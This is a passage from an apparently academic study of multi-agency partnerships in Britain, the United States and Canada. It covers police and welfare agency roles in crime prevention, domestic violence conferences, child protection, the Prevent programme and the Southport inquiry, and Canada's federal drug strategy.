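Members of a forum on one of the London estates met monthly, often without an agenda or a chair chosen in advance, and told the researchers that they were now on first-name terms. When they complained that the police had redrawn the local officer's beat, the officer agreed but did nothing. When they objected to the housing department's rent policy, its representative similarly criticised his own bureaucrats, and rents stayed high. Blagg, Pearson and colleagues (1988) conclude in *Inter-agency Co-operation; Rhetoric and Reality* that such meetings sometimes put surface agreement ahead of substantive discussion. Neither the police nor the housing department had sent anyone who could make commitments on their behalf, so nominal membership was not limited to social workers.

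### Who came to the meetings

Attendance counts from this period are rare. The best come from a project that the Home Office and the national association of Victim Support schemes ran for crime victims on an inner-city estate from 1988 to 1990. Alice Sampson, a member of Pearson's team, evaluated the project and recorded who came to the 18 meetings of its working group, and Welsh reports her figures.

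| Member | Meetings attended, out of 18 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Local Victim Support coordinator (chair) | 18 | 100% |
| Police | 15 | 83% |
| Tenants' association | 14 | 78% |
| Social services community worker | 12 | 67% |
| Neighbourhood housing managers | 11 | 61% |
| Probation service | 8 | 44% |
| Transport police | 6 | 33% |
| Council service for under-fives | 5 | 28% |

The local police attended meetings more often than any council service, as the hypothesis predicts, but the transport police attended less often than social services or housing. The two police forces averaged 10.5 meetings and the three council welfare services 9.3, which is hardly a difference in a group this small. This comparison excludes probation because its officers both help offenders and report them to the courts.

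The members felt powerless beside the Home Office and the national Victim Support body, which had set the project's aims before the group first met. They didn't complain that the police had taken over. Several said that their own agencies regarded the work as marginal and sometimes gave them no time to attend. This fits Wilson's account of executives guarding an agency's main task better than an explanation based on police pressure.

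Mark Liddle and Loraine Gelsthorpe reached a similar result on a larger scale. In a study that began in 1990, they interviewed about 100 people in crime prevention partnerships, most of them in eight areas. They sorted members by contribution in their reports, which Welsh also summarises. A "prime mover" took on a large share of the work, a "supportive passenger" offered encouragement but few resources, and a "sleeping partner" came to meetings but offered neither. Supportive passengers were the most common type. Social services were especially passive, and some of their representatives said that they didn't know their role or that the work was not a priority.

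Yet social services sometimes took a strong lead when the subject was young people, and probation officers were less involved where the partnership concentrated on locks and lighting. This suggests that members judged the work by how close it was to their own, and would have attended more with a different agenda. The police were usually central, but in some areas they deliberately held back so that the other members would feel the partnership was theirs. Some groups rotated the chair for the same reason. Liddle and Gelsthorpe found that leadership usually changed with the work being done.

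### The Morgan Report and the 1998 Act

In 1991, a Home Office working group under James Morgan recommended that local councils, working with the police, should have a clear legal responsibility for crime prevention. The Conservative government did not want councils to take the lead and ignored the report. In *Policing in Partnership*, Howe (2019) faults Morgan's group for offering no evidence that partnerships worked.

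Labour adopted the idea in the Crime and Disorder Act 1998 but gave the duty to councils and the police jointly. They had to audit local crime, consult residents, and publish a three-year strategy, the first of which began in April 1999. Health authorities, probation committees and police authorities had to cooperate. The Police Reform Act 2002 made primary care trusts, which then arranged local health services, responsible for the strategy alongside the council and the police. In law, the police no longer had sole responsibility for crime prevention. This is the opposite of the predicted direction, although few people would have said in 1998 that the police were losing influence.

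Practice did not necessarily follow the law. Howe was a senior officer in Staffordshire and chaired three of the new partnerships. *The Police and Partnership Working* (McCarthy and O'Neill, 2014) brings together two studies from the decade after the Act. McCarthy observed case panels on antisocial behaviour in the south of England from 2006 to 2008 and interviewed 18 of the professionals involved. O'Neill interviewed 25 police officers from four forces in 2008 and 2009.

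Both researchers found strong support for joint work among officers, though the older literature had led them to expect resentment. Officers admitted that they couldn't deal with addiction or family trouble alone. One force paid for summer football tournaments on several estates. Officers new to joint work could find the discussion frustrating because they were used to giving and taking orders, but those who had seen a case go well recommended the approach to their colleagues.

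Even so, McCarthy and O'Neill accept that the police still mostly shaped the agendas, deployed the resources and supplied the administrative support. That makes the police the lead agency in the sense used here, whatever the Act provided. Pearson's team had found roughly the same position twenty years earlier, so the police had kept an existing lead rather than gained a new one. The evidence on goodwill deserves somewhat less weight because 31 of the 43 interviewees were police officers, and social workers might have described the same meetings differently.

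The interviews took place just before the deep cuts to public spending that began in 2010. Howe, who interviewed people in Staffordshire partnerships between 2014 and 2017, found organisations withdrawing support and retreating to their core work. They still had a legal duty to take part, so this looks like the compliance on paper that Hirschman's argument would predict. It is weaker evidence for the first part of the hypothesis, because Howe writes about organisations in general and doesn't show that welfare agencies withdrew more than the police. Cuts to every agency's budget could also explain the withdrawal.

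### Domestic violence forums

Domestic violence is a better test because the police did not found the field. The women's liberation movement opened the first refuge in 1972, and campaigners had set up more than 40 by 1974. Refuges and Women's Aid, the federation many of them joined, provided most of the specialist help, while the police tended to treat violence at home as a private matter.

Local forums spread in the early 1990s, before national policy gave them much attention. Gill Hague and her colleagues at Bristol counted over 200 by 1996. Women's Aid and local refuges founded some, and the police, council departments, probation officers and solicitors founded others. Of the 50 forums that Hague's team mapped, the police were active in 43, refuges in 40, housing departments in 27 and education departments in six.

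The police seem to have joined inter-agency groups quickly. Sharon Grace, whose Home Office research started in 1992, found that only 16 of 24 specialist domestic violence officers belonged to such a group, and people in other agencies told her that the police were markedly reluctant to join. Within a few years, Hague's team found that the police were the most widely represented agency. Grace asked individual officers while Hague's team counted forums, so the findings are not directly comparable, but a real increase is likely. A 1990 Home Office circular had encouraged forces to work with other agencies on domestic violence.

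Some refuge workers felt intimidated by large agencies, including the police, and others felt like "lone trouble-makers" in a meeting that treated them as one voluntary group among many. Hague's team thought that statutory agencies tended to take over the issue and sideline refuges and women's advocates. They also attributed poor attendance to refuges having few staff and constant emergencies. Their figures can't show whether a worker missed a meeting because she had given up on the forum or because a family had just arrived at the refuge.

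The forums had weaknesses that the police did not cause. Hague's team interviewed 70 abused women, of whom five had definitely heard of their local forum and two had any involvement in it. Welsh studied forums in two northern towns around 2000 and concluded that they had made little difference to women's safety, because what happened in the meetings had become detached from the services women used. Her criticism applies to the forums in general, including those in which women's organisations were active.

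After 1998, many of the new crime partnerships made domestic violence a priority. Home Office researchers read 363 of their strategies and found that 86 per cent listed it as a priority, slightly more than the 84 per cent that listed burglary. This was a success for campaigners who had spent years asking the authorities to take the violence seriously. It also moved the issue into bodies whose purpose was to reduce crime.

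Harvie and Manzi (2011), in *Interpreting Multi-Agency Partnerships*, followed this change in a long-running case study of one area. They argue that a criminal justice view of domestic violence displaced the feminist one, which had explained it through men's power and control over women. Managers' short-term targets took priority over longer-term help for victims, and a new language of equality brought more attention to programmes for perpetrators and discouraged dissent. Statutory agencies came to dominate, voluntary agencies lost influence, and women's groups were partly alienated.

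This is the closest the English and Welsh evidence comes to the full hypothesis. Care-based organisations lost influence and a body with a crime reduction purpose became more important, which resembles replacement. But "statutory agencies" include the council as well as the police, and one case study can't establish how often this happened. Harvie and Manzi blame targets almost as much as policing, so a health department with the same targets might also have marginalised the refuges.

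### Risk assessment conferences

Multi-agency risk assessment conferences (MARACs) began in Cardiff in 2003 and narrowed the partnerships' work to high-risk victims. A conference goes through a list of cases, whereas a domestic violence forum might spend a meeting on training or leaflets.

A midwife learns that a patient's former partner has tried to strangle her. The midwife works through a standard list of risk questions, judges the danger to be high, and refers the case. A coordinator adds it to the agenda for the next conference and sends the agenda to every member agency, whose staff search their own files. Before the meeting, an independent advocate asks the woman what she wants, because victims don't attend.

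At the conference, the police report two earlier calls to the address. The housing officer knows that the back door doesn't lock, and a health visitor has noticed that the woman never answers the phone when the man is there. The members agree that housing will fix the door that week, the police will mark the address for an urgent response, and the advocate will explain the plan to the woman and go with her to court. The conference can't order any of this. If he attacks her again within a year and an agency finds out, the case should come back as a repeat.

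The police, who often chair these conferences, also refer most of the cases. They made 63 per cent of referrals across the UK in the 12 months to March 2026, down from 63.5 per cent a year earlier, according to SafeLives' *Marac data*. Their share for the calendar year 2024 was 64 per cent, according to SafeLives' *Marac Data External Key Findings January 24 to December 24*. The police share has therefore fallen slightly, whereas it should be rising if other agencies were steadily withdrawing their cases. The police also answer emergency calls at all hours, so they would probably make more referrals than any other agency even if a hospital chaired the conference.

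The other agencies' 37.1 per cent is substantial. It amounts to nearly 49,000 of the 131,464 cases in SafeLives' *MARAC data* for the same 12 months. Those cases involved 158,977 children and came from 291 conferences, an average of about 450 each. A small refuge that belongs to an average conference therefore has to check its records for eight or nine names a week. That is a lot of work for an organisation with four staff, but very little for a police force with an intelligence department. These national totals can hide conferences where health or education brings no cases.

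Conferences are widespread, but evidence that they benefit victims is limited. Early evaluations in Cardiff reported that many women suffered no further violence in the months after their case was heard, but did not compare them with similar women whose cases had not gone to a conference. Some of the improvement might have happened anyway, since agencies refer people when their situation is at its worst, and it often improves afterwards. The proportion of repeat cases, now 28 per cent, does not settle whether conferences help either, because it leaves out women who were attacked again and told nobody. SafeLives expects between 28 and 40 per cent at an established conference, so a lower rate is not necessarily an improvement.

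The Police Foundation, a British policing think tank, helped set up an experimental panel in one English town to discuss people who were repeatedly involved in violence, as victims or offenders. *Multi-Agency case management* reports that members liked the panel, shared more information and chose cases more systematically, but the people they discussed were involved in further violence no less often than before. The finding is more believable because the Foundation had helped design the scheme and had reason to hope for a better result. The Foundation considers there to be little evidence for case panels in general, including MARACs.

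The conferences may still protect victims, as the people who run them argue. The town's panel dealt with several kinds of violence, and an advocate who gets a lock changed may prevent an assault that no evaluation will count. Harvie and Manzi studied how agencies understood the problem and who had influence, so their findings do not show that conferences harm victims. A conference could make a woman safer even as the refuge that first helped her lost its say in local policy. The present evidence for the loss of influence is somewhat stronger than the evidence for the gain in safety.

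### Police and social workers in child protection

Child protection reverses the usual roles. Social workers have the main responsibility for children at risk, and the police join them when there may have been a crime. Crawford and L'Hoiry (2015), in *Partnerships in the Delivery of Policing and Safeguarding Children*, studied this work in Leeds, where inspectors had recently praised the local safeguarding board. They interviewed six senior managers and held focus groups with 50 frontline staff, including 20 social workers and 15 police officers.

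They found that managers from different agencies trusted one another and could disagree openly, which the managers called having a "professional conversation". Frontline staff all accepted that they couldn't protect children alone. A joint team known as the "front door", which shared an office, worked well because its members learned what each other's jobs involved. Trust was patchier among frontline staff in general, because a social worker might deal with a different officer on every case.

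Other members thought that the police came to case conferences inconsistently, partly because of shift work, and contributed little to the 25 local "clusters" through which schools and social workers cooperated. Crawford and L'Hoiry call this a missed opportunity. So in a body that welfare agencies led and that did mostly welfare work, it was the police, the coercive member, that drifted towards nominal membership. Wilson's argument about turf and mission would predict this drift, which counts against the claim that welfare agencies are especially likely to leave.

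The social workers and youth workers also had reservations. They believed the police concentrated on prosecution, and some preferred to contact them only when they had to, for fear of turning a client into a criminal. The researchers worked on the project with West Yorkshire Police, which may have made some staff more guarded about the police. In *Boundary crossing*, a later paper on the same study, Crawford and L'Hoiry (2019) add that close joint work exposes differences in power and gives people a chance to learn from one another. They also think many of the obstacles identified in the 1980s remain.

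Youth workers in London describe a much more hostile relationship. For *Reimagining youth safety*, Morris-Jarra (2025) interviewed 13 of them, most from the ten boroughs with the highest levels of serious youth violence. They went to the meetings and objected when officers called a child a gang member, because the label would go into the minutes and might come up in court. They also withheld information. One was close to a girl who knew of a man with a gun, and the police wanted the worker to use that relationship to get information. The worker refused because she thought nobody would protect the girl afterwards, and told the girl she would support whatever she decided.

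By attendance, these workers would count as full members, but they voiced objections and refused to share cases, citing confidentiality. Almost all of them also knew a few officers they respected, and eight said the police were useful in finding missing children. The study is small, was not peer reviewed, and was done by a researcher who had worked in the same field, so it shows that this kind of resistance exists but not how common it is.

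### What the police gave up

Howe concluded that formal partnership had encouraged the police in Staffordshire to withdraw from parts of the service and care work they used to do. He compared officers' experience of SPACE, a youth engagement scheme that the force had joined by choice and was involved in from 1983 to 1999, with their experience of the compulsory partnerships that came later. His conclusion suggests that the police were not simply expanding into welfare, because they should then have taken on more care work as partnerships grew.

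The police probably cut back on youth work because a commander can say that holiday activities are the job of the youth service or the housing department once those agencies attend the meetings. Howe's evidence comes from one force, which had employed him for almost thirty years, and the football tournaments that McCarthy saw elsewhere show that not every force gave up such work. The priorities of chief constables and governments also changed over those years, so the 1998 Act may not be the only cause. A researcher who looked only at who chaired Staffordshire's partnerships and what was on their agendas would have seen that the police were central to them, but missed that the force itself was doing less for young people.

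## Programmes against violent extremism in Britain and the United States

Every crime partnership in England and Wales came under the same legal duty in 1998, so the effect of a duty can't be judged from those partnerships alone. Programmes to stop people becoming terrorists allow a rough comparison between Britain, which has a legal duty, and the United States, which had none comparable. British law requires schools, health bodies and councils to take part. In the United States, a White House plan gave tasks to the health and education departments, but no similar statute backed it. The comparison is rough because each British panel discusses named people in one area, while the American body coordinated federal departments.

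### How a referral reaches a panel

Prevent is the part of Britain's counter-terrorism strategy that tries to stop people becoming terrorists or supporting terrorism. It depends on referrals. A teacher who hears a fifteen-year-old praise a massacre can refer him even though he has committed no crime. A minority of those referred go on to Channel, where a panel of local agencies offers support such as organised activities or work on the person's ideology.

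The Counter-Terrorism and Security Act 2015 wrote these arrangements into law. Schools, health bodies, councils and the police must have "due regard" to the need to prevent people from being drawn into terrorism. Each council must ensure that its area has a Channel panel, and the panel's partners must cooperate with it as far as is appropriate and reasonably practicable. The duty to have due regard is much weaker than a duty to attend meetings. A school can do much to meet it by training its staff and telling them how to make a referral, without sending anyone to a meeting.

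Karunanithi (2025), Lancashire's director of public health, described the referral process in a witness statement to a public inquiry. Anyone can make a referral, which goes to the police. Counter-terrorism officers then decide whether the case meets the legal test for a panel. Under the Act, as quoted in a Home Office review of thresholds, there must be reasonable grounds to believe that the person is vulnerable to being drawn into terrorism. If the officers think the case does not meet the test, they close it. The council has no part in that decision and is not routinely told about the referral.

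If the case goes forward, the panel assesses the person against a standard framework and may write a support plan. The plan can't start until the person agrees, or a parent agrees if the person is a child. If the panel decides against support, it must consider referring the person to health or social care services instead. A council official chairs Lancashire's panel, which meets monthly.

The council and the police therefore share the lead. The council chairs the panel, but the police hold the case files and decide which cases the panel sees. The Home Office's *Letter from Home Secretary to Timothy Jacques Response to Lessons for Prevent* (2026) reported that since 2015 police officers had triaged more than 66,000 referrals, panels had considered more than 12,850 cases, and over 5,700 people had agreed to receive support. Roughly four in five referrals never reached a panel. The proportion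 was higher in the Lancashire area in 2024–25, where there were 258 referrals and panels discussed 25 people, though some of the 25 may have been referred the year before.

### What schools send, and what comes back

Referrals to Prevent rose from 6,922 in the year to March 2024 to 8,778 in the year to March 2025, according to UK Parliament's *Prevent Statistics 2025* (2025), a minister's written statement. STV News' *Nearly 10,000 people referred to UK anti-terror programme in decade high* reported from official data that there were 10,293 in the year to September 2025, up 39 per cent on the year before. The last two periods overlap by six months, so the figures don't show two separate annual rises.

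England's Children's Commissioner, an official who speaks for children's interests, analysed 4,715 referrals of children in 2024–25 and found that nearly three in five came from education settings. At least 65 per cent of the school and college cases went back to the education setting when the referral was closed, and 93 per cent of these never reached a panel or went further in the programme. Schools are therefore very active members by number of referrals, but in most of their cases joint work consists of a teacher reporting a pupil to the police and the police returning the case to the school.

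Many of these pupils probably needed help of some other kind. In the year to September 2025, 56 per cent of referrals involved no identified ideology, compared with 8 per cent for Islamist extremism. The Open Rights Group, which campaigns against surveillance, quotes Parliament's Home Affairs Committee as concluding that health, education or community services would suit many of the non-ideological cases better. A teacher may know this and refer the child anyway, because the waiting list for a mental health appointment is long and the police will look at a referral within days. The number of referrals doesn't show whether teachers act for this reason, because they agree with the programme, or because they fear blame after a notorious attack.

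### Project Dovetail

The police administered Lancashire's panel, which began in about 2009, before any statutory duty existed. In autumn 2016 the Home Office began testing a different arrangement in nine areas: Brighton, Croydon, Haringey, Kent, Kirklees, Lancashire, Luton, Oldham and Swansea. Counter Terrorism Policing's *Operation Dovetail* (2016), the guidance for officers in those areas, describes a new, centrally funded post of council coordinator. The coordinator took over much of the work a police officer had done, including building the case, assessing vulnerability and supporting the panel.

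The police kept responsibility for the first assessment of each referral. They had five working days to check their intelligence systems, speak to whoever had made the referral and perhaps visit the family. They closed referrals they judged malicious, misguided or misinformed, and kept any that needed covert investigation or disruption. The guidance barred them from gathering information from other agencies at this stage, because disclosure legally had to serve a purpose such as preventing crime. The police could hardly claim such a purpose if they did not suspect that the person was vulnerable to radicalisation.

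In Dovetail, privacy law gave the police a reason to decide alone. An officer had to judge whether a boy was at risk before asking the social worker who knew him. If the officer wrongly decided that he was not, the social worker would never hear of the case. This complicates the confidentiality explanation, in which welfare agencies withhold information to protect their clients.

Councils gained more authority as the pilot went on. A 2019 Act allowed the Home Office to designate councils that could decide for themselves whether a case should go to a panel. In the North West, the Home Office paid for council supervisors who made this decision after consulting a police sergeant. If the supervisor and the sergeant disagreed, the case went to the panel. The council's vice-chair heard about cases that stopped at this stage and could consider whether the person needed another kind of help.

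| Task | Pilot design, 2016 | Lancashire, later in the pilot | After the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving and first screening | Police | Police | Police |
| Gathering information from other agencies | Council coordinator | Council-run team | Police |
| Deciding whether a case goes to the panel | Police | Council-side supervisor, after consulting police | Police |
| Chairing the panel | Council | Council | Council |

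For a time the government meant to extend this nationally. Conrad (2018), in *Councils take key Prevent strategy role*, reported that the Home Office had promised in a letter to give councils control of the panels' administration and budgets, partly to make Prevent more acceptable to communities. But officials had already slowed the change because the pilots had not solved the problems of sharing police data, handling referrals in smaller towns, and working where police and council boundaries overlapped.

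William Shawcross, a former head of the charity regulator, reviewed Prevent for the government and reported in February 2023. In *How the Shawcross recommendations ignore the Manchester Arena Enquiry*, Prevent Watch, which campaigns against the programme, quotes him as saying that some practitioners told him safeguarding had overtaken the counter-terrorism risk under Dovetail. The Home Office announced in later guidance that case management in the pilot areas would revert to the police, who would make all decisions about which cases went to a panel. Lancashire's pilot ended in 2024.

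The statute still lets either the police or a council refer someone to a panel, so the change does not appear in the Act itself. In Lancashire the council still chairs the panel, but according to Karunanithi, the regional counter-terrorism police now hold all the case information. During the pilot, councils could look for patterns across Channel cases, such as mental illness or a traumatic childhood, but they now receive only monthly totals.

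The sequence of events fits a government decision better than gradual drift. The police regained the work without any welfare agency having to leave, and the council's team was still running when the Home Office decided to close it. The complaint that Shawcross recorded was also about competence, since it implied that council staff were good at care but less good at spotting a terrorist. It is hard to judge whether this was true from the accounts of unnamed practitioners. The case also fits the hypothesis awkwardly, because the police took back a role they had held before 2016 and had given up for several years.

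In 2025 Lancashire's adult services and its education and children's services agreed to review who represented them at the panel. Karunanithi gives no attendance figures, so the reason might have been poor attendance, the wrong people attending, or ordinary caution in a council about to face a public inquiry.

### The Southport attack

In July 2024 Axel Rudakubana, then 17, killed three girls aged six, seven and nine in Southport, a town in north-west England, and injured ten other people. Between 2019 and 2021 his school had raised concerns that led to three Prevent referrals. Each time the police closed the case at the first assessment, and no Channel panel discussed him.

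The Southport Inquiry (2026), chaired by the retired judge Sir Adrian Fulford, published its first report in April. A main finding was that no organisation or multi-agency arrangement took responsibility for the risk the attacker posed. Fulford criticised what he saw as a culture in which agencies passed responsibility to one another or played down their own part. GDN Online reported that he called this the report's "single most important conclusion". The agencies he criticised included the police, Prevent, NHS mental health services and Lancashire County Council.

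He also found a "disturbing lack of clarity" about which agency led, if any did. Police Professional's *‘Fundamental failure’ by police and agencies to assess risk* gives the clearest example. From December 2019, the community safety team of Lancashire's police force believed that Prevent became the lead agency as soon as someone made a referral. But Prevent declined three times to send the case to a panel. Local officers had visited the home of the person referred several times, but the force thought its "role was complete", according to the report quoted by The Justice Gap, a magazine on law and justice.

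This failure differs from exit or nominal membership, because all these agencies were under the 2015 duty and none had withdrawn. Making a referral let each one treat the problem as another agency's responsibility. The duty may even have encouraged this, since an agency can cite a referral as evidence that it complied. The ordinary police passed problems on as readily as the council or the health service did, so the case does not support the idea that welfare agencies are the ones that give up responsibility.

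The Dovetail pilot was running in Lancashire at the time. Middle East Eye's *How Mandelson reviewer failed to probe counter-terror police failings* argues that Fulford never seriously examined the pilot, and that understanding it is central to explaining how Rudakubana was missed. The pilot's division of work does matter, but mainly because the council team could only work on cases that the police passed on. According to a ministerial statement published by UK Parliament, Lord Anderson, the barrister who became Prevent Commissioner, agreed with an earlier review that the first referral should have gone to the council's Channel coordinator. Nobody can know what the coordinator would have found, but the coordinator could at least have asked social care and mental health staff what they knew, which the police at the first stage could not.

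The inquiry's second phase, due to report in spring 2027, will consider whether a single agency or structure should monitor children who pose a high risk of serious harm (Local Government Lawyer, *Southport Inquiry finds fundamental failure*). The police made a similar argument in Counter Terrorism Policing's *Southport attack Prevent Learning Review published*, saying such cases should have "a clear home". Such an arrangement would resolve the confusion over who leads. It would also test Provan and Kenis's expectation that other members become less committed once one organisation takes the lead. The local force's behaviour after each referral suggests that this concern is justified.

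### The American task force

In November 2010, the United States set up a National Engagement Task Force to counter violent extremism, under the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Justice. It disbanded in 2013. In January 2016, the government created the Countering Violent Extremism Task Force, which Homeland Security housed and the same two departments took turns leading. GAO's *Countering Violent Extremism* (2017) audited the effort. Staff were to come from the two lead departments, the FBI, the National Counterterrorism Center (an intelligence body), and other "supporting" departments.

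Security departments therefore led from the start, rather than taking over from a welfare agency. The label "coercive" may not fit both departments, however. The Justice Department has the federal prosecutors and the FBI, but Homeland Security ran its own work on extremism through an Office of Community Partnerships, which met community groups and supported local programmes. Classifying the office rather than the department might mean counting only half the leadership as coercive. The White House had also ruled out using the programme to gather intelligence or build prosecutions.

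Health and Human Services and the Education Department had marginal roles. The national plan of December 2011 contained 47 tasks. According to GAO, Homeland Security, Justice, the FBI and the National Counterterrorism Center were responsible for 44 of them, and the Treasury, Defense and State departments handled the other three. In 2015 the National Counterterrorism Center led a review by ten departments and agencies, which concluded that the work needed broad participation from outside national security. The security agencies had therefore noticed that others were missing and wanted them involved, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that enforcement agencies pushed them out.

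A revised plan in October 2016 listed both welfare departments among those responsible for carrying it out. GAO found that the tasks on which they were partners had no measurable outcomes. The task force's leaders said in April 2016 that they were writing a charter to define each agency's role, but they had not finished it by December. As of November, they had not determined whether Health or Education would produce a strategy of its own.

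This looks like nominal membership, but GAO doesn't record whether either department seconded staff or how senior its representatives were. Neither department commented on the draft audit it received, but that proves little because the recommendations were addressed to Homeland Security and Justice.

GAO checked the 44 domestic tasks as they stood in December 2016:

| Type of task | Completed | In progress | Not started |
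|---|---|---|---|
| Community outreach | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| Research and training | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Building local capacity | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Total | 19 | 23 | 2 |

The agencies tended to finish the work closest to what they already did. Homeland Security added material on extremism to courses at the federal law enforcement training centre. It had only started on the training modules it was to build with departments outside security, and it admitted that the task needed attention. No agency had begun work in federal prisons or found a way to learn from former extremists. Most of this would follow from Wilson's argument about mission, even without any rivalry between police and social workers.

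The lead department also had an advantage in funding. Most of the work had no budget of its own and relied on existing programmes. In 2016 Congress gave Homeland Security $50 million for emergent threats from violent extremism and complex attacks. The department put $10 million of this into a grant programme specifically for countering extremism and $39 million into its existing security grants. A health department that joined the task force would have had to pay for its contribution out of funds meant for something else. Resource dependence theory fits this case reasonably well, although the lead didn't change, so there was no change for the theory to explain.

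By 2019 the main planning document was a framework for Homeland Security alone. GAO's *Countering Violent Extremism* (2021) reviewed this framework, which covered all the department's counter-terrorism activities, and found that it had clear goals but didn't discuss outside factors that might affect them. In 2017 GAO had asked for a strategy that would bind the departments together, which a strategy for one department can't do. The framework gave Health and Education no new reason to stay, but it doesn't prove that they had left, since a department can plan for itself and still sit on a joint body.

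### What the duty changes

British welfare agencies take part much more visibly than their American counterparts did. Councils chair the panels, and schools send in thousands of referrals a year. The legal duty probably accounts for some of this, especially where the council dislikes the policy. But the Lancashire agencies had formed a panel about six years before Parliament required one, and later agreed to try out the council-led version, so some agencies cooperate without being compelled to. Apart from the law, an English council also differs from the American departments in that it already runs social care for the families in question, whereas a federal health department mostly deals with them through grants and programmes run by others.

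A duty also produces a lot of activity that inspectors can count. All Lancashire County Council staff must do some Prevent training every two years, and a counter-terrorism officer at the council tracks who has finished the online course. The Home Office scores the council annually. In the 2025 exercise, it judged that the council had met or exceeded the standard in every area, and it made three recommendations, on risk assessment, licensing and communications. None was about which services came to the panel or what they contributed. Inspectors using this kind of scoring would have trouble distinguishing real compliance from the compliance on paper that Hirschman's scheme predicts.

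Dovetail provides clearer evidence about leadership than the comparison with America. The work moved from the police to councils and back again while the duty stayed the same, so the duty didn't cause either change. The law does protect part of the councils' lead, because it makes them responsible for having a panel, and councils chair the panels throughout the country. But the Home Office could transfer the preparation of cases through guidance and funding, and the police always kept the first screening of referrals, so they can close a referral before it reaches the panel.

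### Teachers and doctors as informants

Critics of the duty object that it makes informants of people whose work depends on trust. A pupil may tell a teacher something frightening because he wants to talk about it, but the teacher is trained to consider a referral that will go to the police. The Open Rights Group calls Prevent a "pre-crime" programme and points out that people may not know they have been referred. University staff have complained that lecturers avoid some subjects for fear of having to refer a student, and researchers have found Muslim students censoring what they say in class. The London youth workers who kept information from the police shared the critics' worry, though they were freer to act on it than a teacher in a state school.

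The government replies that Prevent is a form of safeguarding, like reporting signs of abuse, and that Channel support is voluntary. Prevent's defenders correctly add that the legal duty falls on institutions rather than individual teachers or doctors, who face no penalty under the Act for failing to report. This may not reassure a teacher whose employer makes the training compulsory and whose school has to account to inspectors.

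The argument about consent has a gap, because the person must agree to the support plan but not to the referral or the police checks that follow. Child protection works in a similar way, since a teacher who suspects abuse doesn't need the parents' permission to report it. However, social workers are usually the first to review a report of abuse, while counter-terrorism officers are the first to review a Prevent referral. The objection would be much weaker if counter-terrorism officers did not review these referrals first.

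Surveys suggest that the public is less hostile to Prevent than its critics imply. In July 2019, 58 per cent of people polled viewed it favourably and 8 per cent unfavourably. Among those who said they knew it very well, 80 per cent were favourable, but that group may well include people who work on it. In a 2020 poll by the research firm Crest, 36 per cent of British Muslims supported the principle of focusing Prevent largely on Muslim communities because of the threat from Islamist terrorism, another 38 per cent supported it with some concerns, and 13 per cent opposed it. These polls are several years old. They also measure general opinion, while the objection concerns whether individual pupils will still confide in their teachers.

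Of the people whose cases a panel adopted in the year to March 2025, 767 consented to support and 616 did not, according to the Home Office's *Individuals referred to and supported through the Prevent Programme* (2025). A refusal rate of about 45 per cent is high for a service presented as help. Some may have refused because they distrusted the police, and others because they saw nothing wrong with their opinions or didn't want another appointment. The figures don't distinguish between these reasons, and they leave out anyone who said nothing to a teacher in the first place.

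Several proposals would involve welfare agencies earlier. The Children's Commissioner wants local safeguarding teams to assess children's cases. The MJ, a magazine for council managers, reports that MPs have called for the wider safeguarding system to take some of the pressure off Prevent, and that a Local Government Association adviser has told the Southport inquiry that councils shouldn't have to decide whether someone prone to extreme violence is a potential terrorist. The police are also developing a national online form that would go to them and to the local multi-agency safeguarding hub, where social workers and other agencies screen concerns about children, at the same time. A social worker who already knew the family would then see the referral on the same day as the police, even if the police were about to close it.

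## Canada's federal drug strategy, led by Health, then Justice, then Health again

Health Canada led Canada's federal drug strategy from its early years until the Department of Justice took over in 2007. Health Canada regained the lead in 2016, unlike the councils in Britain's Dovetail pilot, which gained work from the police for a few years and then lost it again. A dozen or more departments carry out the Canadian strategy with their own budgets and meet in joint committees, which are the coordination body in this case.

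### Pillars and partners

Each version of the strategy has "pillars", the types of work it is meant to support. The most disputed is harm reduction, which aims to make drug use less dangerous without requiring people to stop, for example by handing out clean syringes. The Government of Canada's *The New Canadian Drugs and Substances Strategy* (2016) describes the strategies since 1987 as based on prevention, treatment, enforcement "and, at times, harm reduction".

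According to *Harm reduction in name, but not substance*, a study of provincial policies, the federal health department and five provinces set up eight syringe programmes in major cities in 1989, but the federal money ended two years later. In 1992 the cabinet merged the drug strategy with one on impaired driving and called the result Canada's Drug Strategy. The government reaffirmed the strategy in 1998 and listed four pillars, but cut the funding sharply. It renewed the strategy in May 2003 with $245 million over five years.

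| Version | Lead department | Stated pillars |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's Drug Strategy, 1998 and 2003 | Health | Prevention, treatment, harm reduction, enforcement |
| National Anti-Drug Strategy, 2007 | Justice | Prevention, treatment, enforcement |
| Canadian Drugs and Substances Strategy, 2016 | Health | Prevention, treatment, harm reduction, enforcement |

Official documents give different dates for when harm reduction was dropped. The 2016 backgrounder gives 2006, but the Department of Justice Canada's *National anti-drug strategy evaluation* (2012) says the strategy that left it out was announced on 4 October 2007. The later date is more reliable because it comes from the department that ran the strategy. The health minister announced the return of harm reduction on 12 December 2016, and the new strategy replaced the old one on 1 April 2017.

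Changing the lead did not cause any department to leave the strategy. The Department of Justice Canada's *National Anti-Drug Strategy Implementation Evaluation, Final Report*, based on work from 2008 and 2009, lists twelve partners, including Health Canada, the federal police (RCMP), the prison service, the border agency and the prosecution service. All twelve still had spending under the strategy between 2017 and 2022, some under new names. The Canadian Institutes of Health Research, which fund medical research, became a partner while Justice led. The Public Health Agency, the Indigenous services department and the national statistics office had joined by the time of Health Canada's evaluation.

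This is only weak evidence against the first part of the hypothesis, because Health Canada was the only welfare agency among the twelve and so the only one that could have left. It continued to chair the working group on prevention and treatment, and it ran the advertising campaign, the fund for community prevention projects and the main programme of treatment grants to provinces.

The second part of the hypothesis depends on whether the Department of Justice is a coercive agency. A separate office conducted the federal drug prosecutions, and the police and border agency belonged to another department's portfolio. Justice's programmes under the strategy paid for drug treatment courts and for treatment of young offenders, and the section that supported the committees dealt with youth justice and law reform. Classified by its work rather than its name, Justice was a legal policy department.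 The transfer from Health was still a move towards criminal justice, but it is a weaker example of the pattern than a police takeover would have been.

### Where the money went

Kora Debeck and her colleagues in Vancouver audited the federal drug budget before and after Justice took the lead. They openly favoured harm reduction, but their first audit, in 2006, relied on Treasury Board accounts and freedom-of-information requests. According to the B.C. Centre for Excellence in HIV/AIDS's press release on the audit, *Canada’s renewed drug strategy lacks accountability*, the government spent $368 million to address illicit drugs in 2004–05. Enforcement received $271 million, treatment $51 million, research $26 million, and prevention and harm reduction about $10 million each.

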